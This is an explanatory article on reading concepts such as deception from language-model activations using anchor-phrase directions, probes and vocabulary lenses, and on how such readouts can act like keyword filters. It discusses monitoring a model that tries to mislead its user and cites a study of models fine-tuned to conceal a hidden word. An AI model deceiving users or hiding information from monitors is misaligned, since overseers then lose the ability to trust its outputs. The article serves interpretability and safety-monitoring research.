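# Concept vectors built from anchor phrases: cosine-similarity readouts of language models and their keyword-like errors

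## What it means to read a concept from a model's activations

A concept readout is a rule that turns a language model's internal numbers into a score for one idea, such as deception or the French language. One simple way to build a readout starts with a handful of anchor phrases, which are short pieces of text that express the idea. A researcher averages the internal vectors that these phrases produce, then measures how closely the model's vectors on new text point in the same direction as that average. The score is meant to detect the idea however it is worded, but a known risk is that it tracks particular words instead, as a keyword search does.

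### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 300,000 tokens. An embedding layer converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers that share a similar structure then transforms the vectors. Finally, an unembedding step turns the last vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

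The model keeps one running vector for each token position between layers. Each layer computes f(x) from that vector x and adds it back, so x becomes x + f(x). Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues developed this description in 2021 using very small models, according to a 2026 review of their *Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a paragraph of 60 tokens gives 1,920 activations to choose from.

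The choice of layer matters because layers differ in how much context they include. At the embedding layer, the vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and later layers add information from the tokens before it. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect four concepts, including ambition and envy, from the vector of a text's last token in Llama-3-8B. The classifiers' accuracy was little better than chance (50%) at the embedding layer and well above it in later layers.

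### Cosine, probes and AUROC

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: a · c = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … It grows when the vectors point the same way and also when either of them gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

cos(a, c) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

Here ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … The cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in each activation and its direction for deception is c = (3, 4), which has length 5.

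| Activation a | Length of a | Dot product with c | Cosine with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 48 | 0.96 |
| (8, −6) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −25 | −1 |

Doubling the activation from (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles the dot product and leaves the cosine where it was.

A linear probe also scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, w · a + b, but the weights come from training. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, labels them, and uses an algorithm to find the w and b that best separate the two groups. Much of what researchers know about concept directions comes from such probes, but the weights will reflect any difference that helps separate the training examples. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if French text in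 the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to men. A direction built from anchor phrases needs no labelled training set, but it has the same problem on a smaller scale, because anything the phrases happen to share goes into the average.

AUROC measures how well a score ranks texts. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three deceptive texts score 0.31, 0.22 and 0.12, and three honest ones score 0.18, 0.09 and 0.05, the deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. We can't tell from a high AUROC why a score ranks texts well. If every deceptive text in the test contained the word "lie" and no honest one did, a search for that word would also have an AUROC of 1.

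### The linear representation hypothesis

Comparing directions makes sense only if the concept has a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues describe it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space, and they find at least three interpretations of it in the literature. Each implies a prediction about deception.

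- On the subspace reading, matched pairs should differ in a consistent way. The standard example is that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". A false assurance minus its truthful counterpart should likewise give roughly the same vector whether the subject is money or medicine.
- On the measurement reading, a linear probe should recover the probability that the concept is present.
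- On the intervention reading, adding the deception vector to an activation should make the output more deceptive and leave its language and subject alone.

The anchor method relies mostly on the first prediction. If phrases about deception share a component, averaging keeps that component while the rest partly cancels. Deception has an obvious opposite to subtract, but many concepts don't. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether the output is about an animal, and extends the theory to such cases.

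*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, several language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it.

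Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of texts. Given those four, the concept counts as linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts its labels with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. A small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows how much the definition of the concept can matter. Linear probes classified the discs with only 62 to 75% accuracy when the labels were black and white, but with 99% accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The activations contained the information about the board in both cases, but the first probes used the wrong labels for it. Someone who looks for "deception" and finds nothing may also have defined the concept in the wrong way.

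Their definition also distinguishes between the claim that a concept is readable from an activation and the claim that the model's later computation uses it. Papers often conflate the two. A probe or cosine score is evidence only of readability. To test whether the model uses the concept, an experimenter has to change the activation and observe the output.

A space with 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and people have more concepts than that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when each must be linearly readable. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. An activation with no deception in it can therefore have a small positive cosine with the deception direction, because other concepts lie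 partly along it. A score slightly above zero is weak evidence that a concept is present, so the user of a readout needs a threshold.

For these reasons, the hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption. Lee and colleagues found that most papers that invoke it do so to justify using a linear tool. These papers do not test whether it holds for the concept they study.

### The method in five steps

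Take the question "is the model representing deception?" A researcher who wants an answer from anchor phrases proceeds as follows.

1. **Write the anchors.** These might be "I told him a lie", "she hid the truth from the board" and "mislead them on purpose". The researcher also collects a baseline set of unrelated words or texts.
2. **Project them.** Each phrase has to become a vector in the space where the comparison will take place. The plainest way is to run the phrase through the model and take its activation at one layer. Another uses the Jacobian lens, a method that gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer.
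3. **Average.** The concept direction c is the mean of the anchor vectors minus the mean of the baseline vectors. The subtraction takes out what all inputs have in common.
4. **Compare by cosine.** For a new text, the researcher computes cos(h, c) for the activation h at each token position.
5. **Pool and threshold.** The mean or the maximum of the token scores gives one score for the text. The researcher flags the text if that score exceeds a cut-off, preferably one set on examples with known answers.

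A keyword filter for deception flags any text that contains a word from a list (lie, lied, lying, deceive, mislead, trick). It takes little compute, needs no access to the model's internals, and makes it easy to see why a text was flagged. But it wrongly flags "The lie of the land favours the defenders", where "lie" has nothing to do with deception, and misses "I told the auditor the invoices had burned; they were in my desk", which describes a lie without using any of the listed words.

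A readout that tracked meaning would get both sentences right, but a keyword-like readout, whose score depends mainly on which words are present, would repeat the list's mistakes while appearing to measure meaning. This risk arises in step 1, because anchors for deception will nearly always contain words such as "lie" and "mislead", and their average can end up representing those words more than the act of deceiving.

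A third sentence, "Lying to customers is wrong", is harder to classify. The keyword list flags it, and a good readout may well score it high because it is about deception, even though nobody in it deceives anyone. "Representing deception" can mean that the text is about deception, that a character in it deceives someone, or that the model is about to mislead its user. The cosine is a single number, so we can't tell from it which of these raised the score. Someone monitoring a model for safety usually cares about the last, but anchors taken from ordinary prose mostly express the first two.

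### From seed-word dictionaries to concept vectors

The idea is older than today's language models. Psychologists have long measured emotions and moral concerns in text by counting words from dictionaries compiled by experts. Garten and colleagues, in *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018), replaced the counting with a similarity score. They averaged the word vectors of the dictionary entries, averaged the word vectors of the document, and took the cosine between the two averages. A few characteristic words were enough to define a concept, and a short post could score high without containing any of them. But each word had one fixed vector, so "lie" had the same vector whether it meant telling a falsehood or being located somewhere.

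A concept activation vector represents a concept, which the user defines by example, as a direction in the activations of a neural network layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used these vectors with image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a vector for "striped", they gathered photographs of striped things and random photographs, trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary. The vector is therefore a trained probe's direction rather than a mean. To check a vector, they sorted new pictures by their cosine similarity with it, the same measure used in anchor-phrase readouts.

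One of those checks, sorting images by a concept vector, revealed a problem that anchor phrases share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they linked to the suits and ties a CEO might wear. The vector had picked up something that accompanies the concept in photographs. They suggested using such sorting to expose biases in the example images. They also warned that a random set of images will still produce a vector, so they typically repeated the training 500 times against different random examples and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. Averaging anchor phrases carries the same risk, because any list of phrases has a mean, even if the phrases have nothing in common.

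Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the approach to language models, with honesty as their main example. They put each text in a template with a question about how much of a named concept the text contains, and record the model's activations. According to Abdelwahab and colleagues, they then use a statistical method called principal component analysis to extract a concept vector from those activations, and score a new text by the dot product of its activations with that vector. Scoring requires the same template. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that every check therefore needs a separate run of the model, which makes the method unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

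Among these works, the method closest to anchor averaging may be the one Valois and colleagues use. They average the vectors of tokens that share a concept, such as "woman" and "queen" for *female*, and subtract the overall mean. However, their vectors come from the unembedding step, so they represent vocabulary entries without context. Whether the same method works on activations from the middle of a model is a separate question.

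### Why look inside at all

Abdelwahab and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a second language model to detect a concept such as deception in what a model writes. Running a second model for every concept takes too much compute. It would also see only the first model's text, which is unreliable evidence when the first model is trying to mislead. A readout from activations takes a few thousand multiplications per token and does not depend on whether the model's text is honest.

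The case for reading concepts from activations assumes that activations hold information the output leaves out. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested a mild form of this assumption with trained linear probes. They gave four models sentences from company reports and news that human experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance content. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about the topic, and a probe read the same topic from the model's activations. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in all twelve combinations of model and topic. The widest gap was on social content, where Google's Gemma-4-31B-it was right 80.4% of the time and the probe on its activations was right 91.5% of the time.

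That is decent evidence that activations carry usable information beyond the model's answer, but the comparison was uneven. The probe had learned from many labelled sentences, including whatever conventions the experts followed, while the model had only the question. The models in the study also had no incentive to hide information. For detecting deception, the readout matters most when a model does have that incentive, and a probe for topics in financial prose cannot show whether it would still work then.

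## Choosing anchor phrases and averaging them into a direction

Suppose a researcher has n anchor phrases, with activations a₁ to aₙ at one layer, and m baseline texts, with activations b₁ to bₘ at the same layer. Written as a formula, the concept direction is:

c = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n − (b₁ + … + bₘ) / m

Dividing c by its length gives the unit vector ĉ = c / ‖c‖. This does not change cosine scores, but it affects dot products, where concepts with longer vectors would otherwise tend to get larger scores. It also affects experiments that add the direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

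The arithmetic is simple, but the researcher has to make several choices. The anchors can be single words or whole sentences, with or without a surrounding prompt. The researcher also has to choose the number of anchors, the contents of the baseline set, the token position, and the layer. Methods differ on all of these choices, and few are published with a test of the alternatives.

### What averaging keeps

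We can treat each anchor's activation as the sum of three parts: a part s that all inputs share, a part k that all the anchors share, and a remainder eᵢ specific to that anchor. For "she hid the truth from the board", the remainder would include the boardroom and the female subject. The mean of the anchors is s plus k plus the mean of the remainders, and subtracting the baseline mean removes s.

If the remainders point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths, the mean of n of them is about 1/√n as long as a single one. Suppose each remainder is perpendicular to k and three times as long, and the baseline set is large enough that its own remainders average out.

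| Number of anchors | Length of the mean remainder (k has length 1) | Cosine between c and k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.96 |

In this example, the first 25 anchors provide most of the benefit. The factor of three is made up, and the real figure depends on the model, the layer and the phrases.

The remainders also have to be unrelated, which is hard to arrange. Twenty-five rewordings of "I told him a lie" have nearly the same remainder, so averaging them works little better than using one. A feature that appears in half of the anchors keeps half its strength in the average, however long the list gets. This applies to the word "lie" as well as to its meaning.

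The shared part k can also contain more than the concept. For example, phrases about deception nearly all involve a person doing something wrong, usually in a way that harms someone else. Baseline texts about other kinds of wrongdoing can remove this extra content, but adding more phrases of the same kind will not.

### One word per concept

The simplest recipe uses a single word as its anchor. Lindsey (2025) used it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to build concept vectors, then added them to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything.

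1. Put a word, in lower case, into the prompt "Tell me about {word}", followed by the label that opens the model's reply.
2. Record the residual-stream activation at one layer on the last token of that label, a colon. This is the last position before the model starts to answer.
3. Do the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "gondolas", "vinegar" and "courage", and average the results.
4. Subtract that average from the activation for the chosen word.

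The colon is the same token in every prompt, so any difference between two activations there must come from the word earlier in the prompt. The vector therefore doesn't contain the raw embedding of the word's token, which it might if step 2 used the word's position. However, as Lindsey notes, the model is about to talk about the word at that point. A direction for "deception" made this way may respond when a model is preparing to discuss deception, even if it isn't preparing to deceive anyone.

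In the formula, n is 1. Only the baseline is averaged, so the vector keeps everything peculiar to the chosen word. For example, the vector for "secrecy", one of the 50 words in the main experiments, presumably includes some of the word's associations with governments and spies.

Most of the 100 baseline words name physical things (one of them, "butterflies", is listed twice). Subtracting their mean from the vector for "secrecy" therefore leaves a vector that still includes the general difference between abstract nouns about people and nouns like "desks" and "gondolas". A baseline that included words such as "theft", "cruelty" and "loyalty" would probably work better for a readout of deception.

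These impurities mattered less for Lindsey's purpose. He judged the recipe effective because adding a vector strongly enough made the word influence the model's responses, and a vector can pass that test even if it also carries other content. He warns that the vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one, and recommends trying several ways of obtaining them. He also notes that the reverse of such a vector has no obvious meaning, because the average of many unrelated nouns is not the opposite of anything. A negative score on a deception direction built this way is therefore not a sign of honesty.

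### Sentences and their opposites

Replacing the baseline with texts that express a contrasting idea can give the negative side of the direction a meaning. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For concrete nouns, it followed Lindsey's baseline subtraction. For each of five concepts that were more abstract, including betrayal, appreciation and shutdown, a language model wrote 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, and the researchers subtracted the mean of the negatives from the mean of the positives. They averaged over all the tokens of the prompt instead of using one position.

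The positive sentences for betrayal include "He betrayed my trust", "I was stabbed in the back" and "The spy leaked our plans". Their negative counterparts are "He respected my trust", "I was supported all along" and "The spy protected our plans". Only the first positive sentence contains a form of the word "betray", so averaging should reduce the word's contribution to the direction and keep more of the meaning. Trust, spies and plans appear on both sides and largely cancel. But something bad happens to the speaker in all three positive sentences and in none of the negative ones, so the direction may also respond to text about other harms, such as a burglary.

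One pair in the shutdown set consists of the positive sentence "You are about to be shut down" and the negative sentence "You are not about to be shut down". Subtracting the negative from the positive removes most of the effect of the words "shut down", which should make the readout less keyword-like, but the resulting direction also encodes whether a sentence contains "not". Negative sentences that use the same words without negation, such as "They shut down the old cinema last year", would avoid this.

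Hahami and colleagues used their vectors only to disturb the model's activations, so we can't tell from their results which of the two recipes better detects a concept in new text.

### Pairs that differ in one token

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) takes the idea of matched opposites further. Its system uses a language-model agent to investigate the activations of another model, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. To detect a named concept, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the token that carries the concept, and marks that token. The paper's example for gender is "The doctor said she would call back", paired with the same sentence containing "he". The system averages the activations at the marked tokens separately for each side of the pairs, then computes the unit vector from one mean to the other.

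When the agent writes the sentences in pairs, each positive has a counterpart with the same subject and grammar, and these cancel in the subtraction. Pairing doesn't affect the calculation, because the mean of the differences (p₁ − q₁), (p₂ − q₂) and so on equals the mean of the p's minus the mean of the q's, however they are matched. The agent is also instructed to vary the grammar, professions and domains across pairs, so that the direction doesn't depend on one type of sentence.

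The resulting directions did well without training. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested them on ten concepts from an existing benchmark, scoring each text by the highest dot product between the direction and the activation at any token. They compared the directions with an activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, and with the matching latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The test included hard negatives, which were texts on a related topic that avoided the concept.

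| Method | Mean AUROC, all negatives | Mean AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from 25 pairs | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE latent | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The hard-negative column is based on only 48 texts across the ten concepts. The concepts were also easier than deception. One concept was references to objects in JSON, a data format, and its hard negatives were code that handled data without referring to JSON. A search for the string "JSON" might have done as well, so the test can't show whether the readout responds to meaning or to something like keywords.

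Their test on gender is more informative. It used versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user was male, or female, without saying so. The system read the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, which carry no gender, and got the assumed gender right 94% of the time. A direction that represented only the words "she" and "he" should have failed here, so this is good evidence that anchors built around specific words can produce a direction that responds when those words are absent. But the conditions were favourable, because fine-tuning had put exactly this attribute into the model. The readout also used the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning, and someone monitoring an ordinary model has no "before" version to compare against.

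Gender also suits this recipe because English expresses it in single words, which is mostly not true of deception. The pair "She told him the truth" and "She told him a lie" would put the most obvious keyword at the marked position. In "I told the auditor the invoices had burned; they were in my desk", no single token expresses the deception, so there is nothing to mark.

### A name, a definition or a set of texts

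In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) allow any text to represent a concept, including its name, a definition or a collection of related writing. They run the text through the first part of the model and scale the resulting vector to unit length, without subtracting a baseline. They score a new text by the cosine between its activation and this vector.

They tried this with 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system on a small sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector and doesn't generate text. They replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from the 100 concept scores, then retrained the later layers to adapt. A classifier of news articles was 91.6% accurate on the original model and 91.8% on the altered one, so the 100 scores together kept the information the classifier needed. This doesn't show that each score measures the concept it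 is named after, because 100 other directions might have kept the same information.

Bidusa and Markovitch ran a more direct check on reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses. When they turned down the score for "Economy", some reviews that complained about prices changed from negative to positive. We would expect this if the direction stands for money matters, but they give only a few examples and don't report how often it worked.

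A definition such as "causing someone to believe what is false" has some appeal as an anchor for deception because it contains none of the words on a typical keyword list. But it is still only one anchor, and it adds a dictionary style to the vector.

Leaving out the baseline is riskier in a generative model. Without the subtraction, the part that all inputs share stays in every concept vector and raises every score. When Balasubramanian and Feizi searched a store of 26 million activations for the ones most similar to a given vector, they first subtracted the average activation, because otherwise the search returned generic text whatever the query. The problem may be milder in sentence encoders, which learn to produce vectors that users can compare by cosine. Bidusa and Markovitch left generative models for future work.

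### Token position, layer and template

Hahami and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a phrase, including the anchor words themselves, where the activation probably carries the most information about the word. The last token's activation can draw on the whole phrase and depends less on any one word, but it can also reflect the full stop or what the model predicts will come next. Lindsey used the colon before the reply, which ties the direction to what the model is about to output. A replication of his work, run on Google's Gemma 3 27B, found that the choice of token position can change the results.

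Most of Lindsey's experiments on Claude Opus 4.1 worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, but one worked best only slightly past halfway. He extracted each vector and added it back at the same layer, so the best layer depended both on where the model represents the concept and on where adding a vector affects its answers. A readout depends only on where the model represents the concept, so it would be better to try several layers on labelled examples than to copy the two-thirds figure.

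A prompt template makes the anchors uniform and can draw out the concept, but it also adds content. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of ways to measure social bias in language models, names the template as one of three main factors, along with the choice of seed words and the method of turning them into vectors. It questions whether templates designed to be free of meaning really are. With a seemingly neutral template such as "Tell me about {word}", running baseline words through the same template and subtracting their vectors removes the template's constant effect, but not the way it changes the reading of a particular word. "Tell me about lies" is a request for an essay on a subject, and the model may represent "lies" differently there than in "he lies to her".

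A direction built from templated prompts may fit monitored text less well, because that text usually has no template around it.

### How much the direction depends on the anchors

Researchers who measure social bias in word embeddings, the fixed word vectors used in older dictionary methods, have faced this question for longer. They define a concept such as gender by a list of seed words, much as anchor phrases define deception. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected seed lists from earlier work and examined them on three English-language corpora. They catalogued social biases and linguistic features of the lists that can affect later measurements, and found that researchers often reuse lists outside the settings they were made for. They recommend documenting and evaluating a seed list before relying on it.

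A reproduction of that work, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), divides the claimed causes of instability into the order and pairing of the seeds, the selection of the seeds, and their similarity to each other. Anchor averaging is unaffected by order and pairing, because neither changes the mean, but it is fully vulnerable to the other two causes.

In a 2023 comparison, researchers tested whether a direction built from a single pair of anchor words could pick the more pleasant of two short scenarios. The direction was Llama-2-7b-chat's activation for "Love" minus its activation for "Hate", with both words placed in a prompt about the amount of happiness in a scenario. It picked the right scenario about 78% of the time. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, reached about 83% after training on thousands of labelled pairs. Random directions reached about 60% in the later layers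 once the researchers had flipped them to point towards the pleasant side, so the fair baseline for the 78% is 60% rather than 50%.

This is a strong result for two words, although pleasantness is very close in meaning to "love" and "hate". In the same comparison, the researchers removed the Love-minus-Hate direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did as well as one trained on untouched activations. Removing the difference between the means of the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, computed from the labelled pairs, took out most of the information. The single pair therefore gave a direction related to pleasantness, but most of the model's information about pleasantness lay elsewhere.

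Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, measured how much a direction moves when the examples change. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each of 16 concepts, such as birds and towns. Then they drew 1,000 of each kind at random, trained a logistic regression probe on the activations, and repeated this 1,000 times. For birds, the cosines between the resulting directions were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, or angles of about 26 to 37 degrees. The directions agreed more closely in deeper layers.

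That is a lot of variation for samples from one pool of texts by one author. Two people who each write 20 phrases for deception will use different words and have different ideas of what counts, so their directions could be further apart. But these were trained probes, and many different sets of weights can separate the same examples. A mean over 1,000 texts would probably vary less. The 0.8 to 0.9 range is therefore not a reliable estimate for anchor averages.

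To account for this spread, Zhao and colleagues treated a concept as a distribution of directions around a central one. They estimated the centre and the variation in each dimension from the 1,000 probes, then generated new directions close to the centre. These usually classified texts at least as well as the individual probes. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each probe, just as it does for each phrase in the table of anchors above.

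They also found that related concepts had similar directions. The directions for the four kinds of sports event were especially similar in all three models. A direction for motor races may therefore largely represent sport in general, and a direction for deception may likewise partly represent misconduct in general.

It is less clear whether a mean is a better direction than a trained probe. Zhao and colleagues used both to make Llama-2-7b-chat write more joyful film reviews. The highest average joyfulness score was 1.8 with the mean difference and 3.0 with a single trained probe. In the 2023 comparison, on the same model, logistic regression was worse than most other methods at changing the text when applied in later layers. The two experiments used different concepts and added the vectors in different ways, and neither shows which direction reads a concept better.

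A researcher can at least measure how stable a set of anchors is. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) borrows the idea of internal consistency, meaning that different words for the same concept should give similar results. To apply this to anchor phrases, the researcher can split the list in half at random, build a direction from each half with the same baseline, take the cosine between the two directions, and repeat with other splits. A low value means that the list is too short or too mixed. A high value means only that the halves agree, which can happen simply because every phrase contains the same word, such as "lie".

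## The space the phrases are projected into

Averaging the vectors of a set of anchor phrases gives a direction in the space those vectors came from. Most of the recipes above run each phrase through the model and keep its activation at one layer. A researcher can also represent an anchor by its effect on which words the model is likely to output, or train a second model to turn a written description into an activation. The same phrases give a different direction in each space, and a high cosine similarity means something different in each.

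| Space | What an anchor becomes | What a high cosine suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at one layer | The activation the model computes when it reads the phrase | The new text puts the model in a similar state to the anchors |
| Vocabulary, through the logit lens | The direction the model's last step uses for a token | The activation would favour the anchor words if the model stopped at this layer |
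| Vocabulary, through the Jacobian lens | The direction that, on average, makes a token more likely now or later | The activation tends to make the model say the anchor words at some point |
| Text mapped back by an autoencoder | The activation a trained model predicts from a description | The activation resembles one that fits the description |

### Raw activations and the logit lens

A raw activation holds everything the model has computed at a position, including the phrase's grammar, its language and a guess at the next token. A direction in this space can therefore stand for a concept that has no name. But the direction is hard to check, because we can't see from thousands of numbers what the anchor phrases shared besides deception. The researcher also has to build a new direction for each layer, because later layers may represent the same thing in different coordinates.

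Vocabulary-space methods describe the activations of every layer in terms of the model's tokens. They borrow the model's last step, unembedding, which uses a matrix W_U with one row for each token. The model rescales its final activation (written "norm" below), takes the dot product with every row, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_final))

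The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described on the forum LessWrong in 2020, applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer to produce a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

In this space the anchors are tokens, and each token's vector is its row of W_U. Suppose the anchors are "lie", "trick" and "fraud", with vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, and c is their mean. For any activation h:

h · c = (h · v₁ + h · v₂ + h · v₃) / 3

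The score on the averaged direction is the average of the three words' scores, and the cosine only rescales it. The readout therefore works like a keyword list applied to the words that score highly for an activation instead of the words in the text. It can respond to a lie that contains none of the three words, but only if one of them, or a word with a similar vector, scores highly for the activation.

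The logit lens works best in late layers because their coordinates are close to those of the final layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried it on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer the unstated word "Mars" in order to answer "red". Both words appeared in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth, the top-ranked tokens were fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

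A lens can also help check a raw direction. Researchers often apply the logit lens to the direction and read off its top words. If a deception direction gives "he", "told" and "said", it probably encodes some of the anchor phrases' grammar.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to correct for the change of coordinates between layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it describes how a small change to each number in an activation at layer ℓ would change each number in the final-layer activation. They compute it as follows.

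1. Run the model on a prompt and choose an activation h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a small change to h would affect the final-layer activation at position t and at every later position t′.
3. Average the results over all the positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.

In symbols, with E for the average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

The readout multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last step:

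lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. A researcher would average J-lens vectors to build a concept direction in this space.

The method averages Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Including later positions lets a word rank high even when the model isn't about to say it. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

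Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known word without writing it. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though the margin was modest on two. Its readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues call a vector x part of the J-space if it is a sum of a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights:

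x = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

The sum is usually limited to 25 vectors. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, which would have to contain the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each.

A toy model with two numbers per activation and three tokens shows the difference. Its J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "trick", (0, 1) for "secret" and (−1, −1) for "bank", and each sum can include only one vector. The J-space is three half-lines that start at zero. The sum of "trick" and "secret", (1, 1), is on none of them, and neither is the negative of "trick", (−1, 0). If each sum can include more vectors, the J-space is a union of cones instead of half-lines.

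If any weights were allowed, the three toy vectors could be combined to produce every point in the plane. Real J-lens vectors likewise span the whole residual stream, because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. The J-space is smaller than the space of all activations only because the number and sign of the weights are limited.

The mean of a few anchor token vectors therefore stays in the J-space, but subtracting a baseline mean introduces negative weights and can move the result outside the space. We can still compute a cosine with a direction outside it, but a negative score has no clear meaning, as with Lindsey's vectors.

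### The same concept in two spaces

To compare the two kinds of direction, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from raw activations with Lindsey's one-word recipe, then found the sum of 16 J-lens vectors closest to each. This sum, the concept vector's J-space part, accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. If variance here means squared length, the cosine between a concept vector and its J-space part is about 0.25.

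The J-space part, though small, still had the most effect on the model's output. The researchers prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item's vector for another's before the model answered. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item in the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size. So most of a raw concept vector has little to do with the model's ability to name the concept.

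In another of their experiments, they show that the two kinds of readout can disagree about the same text. They gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They then scored the activations with the J-lens vector for "python" and with a mean-difference direction, which they built from real examples of each language and from which they removed the J-space part. The instruction raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations. The mean-difference score stayed near its baseline, though it did rise when the code was really Python.

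In the opposite case, a past-tense sentence raised the mean-difference score for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In these tests, the raw direction tracked properties of the text, while the J-lens tracked what the model had been asked to think about it. The experiment didn't cover deception, but a raw direction for it might similarly respond to a deceptive passage, and a J-lens score might respond once the model has labelled the passage as deceptive.

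In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found a similar gap between a trained linear probe and a vocabulary readout. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to use one of five hidden words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. Half learned to give helpful clues, and half learned to refuse. A probe trained to identify the word from a reply's average activation was nearly perfect, even when the reply was about something unrelated.

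The vocabulary readout subtracted the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned copy's mean and applied the logit lens to the difference. The hidden word ranked high when a cooperative copy was giving a hint. It ranked much lower when copies refused or handled unrelated requests, and in some of these settings it did about as well as a baseline with shuffled labels.

These results don't establish that the activations held the word in a form the vocabulary readout couldn't show. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that examples from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise each copy from any trace of its fine-tuning, whether or not the word was active at the time. They also applied the logit lens only halfway through the model, where the J-lens might have done better.

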